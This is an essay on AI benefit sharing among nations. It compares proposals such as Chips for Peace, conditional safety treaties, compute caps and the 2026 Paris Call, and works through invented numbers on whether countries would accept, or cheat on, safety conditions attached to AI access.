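Checking a country's readiness before choosing a mechanism can prevent a lot of waste. *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing*, published by Tech Policy Press, says few countries are ready to adopt the most advanced systems. Ho and colleagues warn that there are much more fundamental obstacles than lack of access, so a programme would also have to support education, infrastructure and local companies.

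Suppose Malawi wants AI to read chest X-rays. A fund financed by AI profits could pay for the scanners, the supplier could hand over the software and train local engineers, and the software could be a narrow image model with no dangerous capabilities. The three pillars are compatible in this case, but they would conflict if a Malawian university asked for the weights of a frontier model to design new drugs, because the same model might help somebody design a toxin.

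An Oxford workshop in September 2025 contributed to the framework. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published four mechanisms from it ahead of the New Delhi summit:

- a public AI infrastructure, inspired by India's digital payment system, that would offer partner countries datasets, models and computing credits, with standards for safety and consent built in from the start;
- a review, led by developing countries, of the good and harm that AI does there after its release;
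- patent pools and open licences like those that widened access to medicines, with safeguards against the spread of dangerous tools;
- coalitions of countries that share a need, such as compute or skills, whether they are rich or poor.

Under the infrastructure proposal, a clinic that downloads a tested model also gets the safeguards, and its government doesn't have to promise anything in return. This works for faults in the model itself, but it would not stop a government from using a sound model to spy on journalists. To prevent that, the supplier would also need terms of use and a way to enforce them. The workshop's organisers wanted governments to commit to open-weight models and representative datasets in the New Delhi declaration, but the declaration included a voluntary charter on access instead.

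### The exchange in Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes a more explicit bargain, named after Eisenhower's nuclear plan. Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher who used to work at OpenAI, would have the United States and its democratic allies lead a group of countries that make three commitments:

- **Safety regulation.** Each member makes frontier systems in its territory meet common standards against global catastrophe. It monitors large cloud providers to find out who is building such systems. Models without dangerous capabilities fall outside the agreement.
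- **Benefit sharing.** The states that gain most from frontier AI pay for programmes that spread its benefits, especially to members in the Global South. Recipients could choose among subsidised models, help with adapting them, reserved computing time, training and cash.
- **Non-proliferation.** Members keep high-risk models, and the chips to build them, from countries outside the group. They use export controls, protection against theft and possibly mechanisms built into the chips.

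The group's power would come from hardware. When O'Keefe wrote, the United States and its allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, made about 90% of advanced AI chips, and ASML, a Dutch company, was the only company that made the machines needed to print them.

A central organisation would issue the safety standards, and each member would write them into its own law. O'Keefe suggests three kinds of checks. Experts from the organisation would inspect members. Members would also assess one another, as happens in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The most powerful members would continue to use intelligence, law enforcement and diplomacy. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and models.

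The bargain would require less of a country like Ghana than it may seem to. Ghana has no frontier developer to regulate, so it would mainly have to control the use of dangerous models, monitor its large data centres and prevent chip smuggling. The states that build frontier AI would have the heaviest duties and provide most of the benefits, which makes the bargain fairer in this respect than the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

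But the plan depends on US leadership, and the United States now rejects global governance of AI and already offers its technology on its own terms. O'Keefe also acknowledges that nobody knows whether inspectors could verify compliance at an acceptable cost, that governments may be lenient with their national champions, and that arms control bodies are often short of money. A government that built frontier AI would probably be harder to regulate than a company.

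### Treaties that put conditions on development

Other proposals make safety a condition for continuing to develop a model, regardless of who later gets access to it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" that would apply above a compute threshold. Developers would have to pass audits of their models, protection against theft and internal management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

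This would give the institutes far more authority than they have now, and their tests may not be good enough to justify it. Scholefield and colleagues point out that evaluation is still an immature science, and Britain's institute says that evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe. A small change in the wording of a question can greatly alter a model's score, and a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. The institutes could therefore stop a harmless model or approve a dangerous one.

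The amount of training computation that triggers oversight also affects development. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for international agreements set this threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model with a billion parameters on 200 billion words or word fragments takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. The lowest threshold would therefore put a small national language model under international oversight, while the highest would cover only models that take thousands of times more computation to train.

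Treaty drafts tend to be much firmer about restrictions than about benefits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, proposes a precise limit on computing power for AI. It also commits members to collaborate "in good-faith" on measures to distribute AI's benefits globally, but names no sum, date or penalty. A poor country that signed it would accept the limit without knowing how much it would receive or when.

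*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis, offers members a larger benefit, a share of the economic gains from a single international laboratory that would develop the most advanced AI. Members would not necessarily see its internal research, and the laboratory would check scientific results for safety risks before releasing them. This separates the benefits from the dangerous technology better than shipping chips does. But states with frontier companies would have to hand their most valuable work to the consortium, and a share of the gains may not persuade a government that expects to win the race alone.

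### A worked example of the bargain

Suppose, using invented numbers, that access to a supplier's AI is worth 10 to a country, and that the supplier's safety conditions reduce this value by 4 because the country must pay testers, add security measures and give up some uses. The country gains 6 by accepting, so it should accept if it would otherwise get nothing. If a rival offers AI worth 7 with no conditions, the country is better off taking that offer.

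| Change to the example | Value of the conditional deal | Value of the rival's offer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 − 4 = 6 | 7 | Rival's offer |
| Compliance also protects the country's own people, worth 2 | 10 − 4 + 2 = 8 | 7 | Conditional deal |
| The supplier pays half the cost of compliance | 10 − 2 = 8 | 7 | Conditional deal |
| Both suppliers set the same conditions | 10 − 4 = 6 | 7 − 4 = 3 | Conditional deal |
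| Nobody can detect cheating | 10, without compliance | 7 | Conditional deal, then cheating |

Some safety conditions benefit the recipient country more than others. Tests in local languages and an incident response team protect the country that pays for them, while a ban on renting computing power to Chinese companies mainly protects the United States. A supplier that faces a rival should therefore prefer conditions that protect the recipient, or pay for the others itself.

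The suppliers would not have to agree on every condition. In the example, any requirement that reduced the value of the rival's offer by more than 1, to below 6, would be enough. An American-Chinese agreement on one or two undemanding rules, such as a common incident report, could therefore protect stricter rules that only one country imposes.

Whether a country takes the AI and ignores the conditions depends on its chance of being caught and on what happens afterwards. Let *p* be the probability that inspectors catch it, and suppose that it then loses all access.

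- **Without a rival**, a cheat can expect 10 × (1 − *p*). This is less than the honest country's 6 only if *p* is above 0.4, so inspectors must catch more than 40% of cheats.
- **With the rival's offer available**, an expelled country can still take the 7. A cheat can then expect 10 − 3*p*, which never falls below 7. Honest compliance, worth 6, is the worse choice even if inspectors catch everyone.
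- **With local value of 2 as well**, honesty is worth 8. It beats cheating if inspectors catch more than two-thirds of cheats.

O'Keefe worries about a country that leaves the agreement but keeps shared chips and models. If keeping them preserves half the value of access, inspectors must catch more than 80% of cheats even without a rival. Online access makes the threat of expulsion stronger because the supplier can cut off that access completely.

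Countries also have to judge whether the supplier will deliver what it promised. A government might value the promised technology at 10 units and put the cost of compliance at 4. If it must comply in full first and thinks there is only a 60% chance of getting the technology, the deal's expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 4, or 2 units. Suppliers could reduce this problem by delivering in stages, with some benefits at the start.

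A country may be able to take both offers, which is roughly what Kazakhstan is trying to do. If the two deals together are worth 12, minus 4 for the conditions, the country ends up with 8 rather than the 7 it would get from the rival's deal alone, so it is still better off accepting the conditions. A supplier that demands exclusivity may therefore lose a partner that would have accepted its safety conditions.

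Free open-weight models already provide much of what a rival could offer. Dennis and colleagues note that users in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 and similar models hundreds of millions of times. Many of the strongest open-weight models now come from China. A health ministry that needs only such a model has little reason to accept safety conditions, but one that needs the newest defences against hackers may have no good alternative to accepting them.

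### The Paris Call and conditions on suppliers

Governments can also place conditions on the companies that sell AI. On 9 November 2026, President Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace where the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security was agreed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain as signatories, along with ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part.

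The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) begins with a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", and describes its aim as laying the foundations for safe adoption. In it, governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and testing tools. Macron said the other priorities were sharing alerts after serious incidents and making developers more responsible for their models.

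Companies also promised mechanisms to shut down their models and, where appropriate, testing by outsiders. But the Call sets no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth, Stanciuc reports. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) labels the text a "diplomatic statement", so companies can ignore it without breaking the law. The shutdown promise also means much less for open-weight models, including those Hugging Face hosts for others.

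In a message to the Bridgetown summit two weeks later, Macron said companies should have to accept the Call's principles before entering markets, which would penalize those that refused. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* had already described an international body that could check whether countries had introduced rules on model registration, disclosure and "tripwires" (warning signs that require action), and then make market access depend on compliance with global standards. This would demand more than accepting principles, because Google could sign the Call without changing anything it does but would have to register its models to meet a registration rule.

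Making market access depend on safety commitments works only if the market is worth the cost of complying. If the required tests cost a developer $5 million a year, it would pay that to keep selling in the EU, but not to sell $2 million worth of services in Barbados. The six countries that signed have about 140 million people and produce roughly 7% of the world's output. The EU as a whole has much more influence and can already enforce the AI Act against foreign companies.

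Small countries could reduce the cost by accepting European test results and adding a short test in their own language. They would gain from the EU's bargaining power without giving the supplier anything in return. They would still depend on European officials to choose most of the tests. None of the Call's six signatories is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

### Conditions as coercion

Dennis and colleagues describe two ways a powerful state could abuse conditional access. It could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then present an exemption as a benefit. It could also supply AI on generous terms, wait until hospitals and tax offices relied on it, and then threaten to withdraw it unless the recipient government changed an unrelated policy. The American order of June 2026 showed how quickly a supplier could act, although it was not a demand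 of this kind. *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that European control over AI was "the obsession" at the G7 and a Paris technology fair days later.

Even ordinary commercial terms can limit a country's independence. Dennis and colleagues cite the UN climate system's Clean Development Mechanism, under which many technology transfers came with intellectual property clauses that made it hard for recipients to adapt green technology. An AI supplier could similarly forbid a country from developing competing models or require it to use the supplier's cloud services.

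The usual reply, that no country has to accept the offer, is convincing only if the country has a reasonable alternative. The worked example suggests that conditions are also hardest to impose in that case. A better reply is that governments can limit what suppliers may ask. The IAEA's Statute already prohibits making technical cooperation subject to political conditions that are incompatible with the Statute. An AI agreement could restrict suppliers to conditions that address a stated danger and apply equally to their own companies. Suppliers could then require countries to report serious incidents, but not to use one company's cloud.

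Recipients also need protection after they comply with safety commitments. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from the think tanks that advise the G7, recommends binding rights of access, shared control of infrastructure and clauses that guarantee continuity of service. An independent panel could decide whether a country had broken the rules, so that the supplier did not judge its own dispute. Suppliers would still need to be able to suspend access in an emergency, but they could be required to justify doing so within days.

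### The spread of dangerous capabilities

Wider access also gives more people a chance to misuse AI. Dennis and colleagues warn that it could help governments with intrusive surveillance and terrorists with biological weapons. Support for new frontier developers could also intensify competition and lead companies to cut safety tests. Dennis and colleagues accept that these harms could outweigh the benefits.

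Suppliers can reduce the danger by keeping control of the most capable systems. A developer can offer a model over the internet instead of releasing its weights, and limit how far users can modify it. A cloud provider can look for computing patterns that suggest somebody is training a high-risk model. Researchers have also proposed controls built into chips, but Dennis and colleagues say these need much more work.

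Each safeguard limits the recipient's self-determination. A Kenyan laboratory that uses donated computing time may not want a foreign company to monitor its research, and a supplier that can lock a chip remotely has leverage over the user for as long as the chip runs. Officials could limit the monitoring to very large computing jobs, which would exempt most health, farming and language projects.

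### Chips in exchange for Chinese promises

In the riskiest version of the bargain, the United States would send advanced American chips to China in return for promises about safety. China could break those promises the day after delivery and still use the chips for years. It could use them for its armed forces, and outsiders would struggle to tell what it was training on them. China also has its own reasons to prevent an AI catastrophe, so the United States might trade chips for precautions that China would have taken anyway.

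There are two main arguments for considering some exchange of access for safety commitments. First, O'Keefe points out that American leverage may decline because China is building an independent chip industry. Second, a rival that expects permanent exclusion has little reason to accept limits. Dennis and colleagues suggest that if the United States had a dominant lead, it might offer competitors restricted benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe, but they stress the political and security difficulties of doing so.

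These arguments support a narrower deal than selling chips in return for a general safety promise. The United States could rent out computing power to China in small amounts, release more only after inspectors had confirmed that China had taken a specific step, and stop if China refused them access. The two governments could also cooperate without trading chips. The United States already shares satellite tracking data with China to prevent collisions in space, and the two could exchange warnings about AI accidents on the same basis. Until inspectors can verify how a country uses its chips, refusing to sell them in return for a general promise is the sensible policy.

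### The case for sharing without conditions

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. They compare the obstetric forceps, which the Chamberlen family of London kept secret for more than a century while mothers and babies died in difficult births, with the three-point seat belt. Volvo, whose engineer Nils Bohlin invented the belt in 1959, let other manufacturers use the design without payment. The belt has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

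Their case rests on five arguments: human rights, the duty to do good, the unfairness of circumstances of birth, humanity's shared contribution to knowledge, and injustice in the world economy. If they are right, a government that makes access to medical AI depend on a safety treaty may be withholding something patients already have a claim to. Patients also have no control over whether their own government signs.

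Gabriel and Kasirzadeh recognise that the human rights argument has limits. It is strongest when a technology is the only way, or the best practical way, to meet a basic need, and they think most uses of AI do not yet meet that standard. A right to benefit from a technology is also different from a right to possess it. A farmer can benefit from a flood warning without access to the model behind it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also accept restrictions on uses that threaten human rights, such as surveillance by authoritarian governments.

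Conditions also take time and skilled staff to negotiate and check, and many useful forms of help carry too little risk to justify the effort. Dennis and colleagues recommend that donors start immediately with digital infrastructure and narrow applications for health, farming and public services, while governments discuss terms for more powerful technology. A rural internet connection needs ordinary checks against fraud, but no promise about frontier AI. A large computing cluster needs enforced rules on its use. No promise is enough to justify sharing the weights of a model that could help make a biological weapon, because penalties for breaking the promise could not recover copies of the weights.
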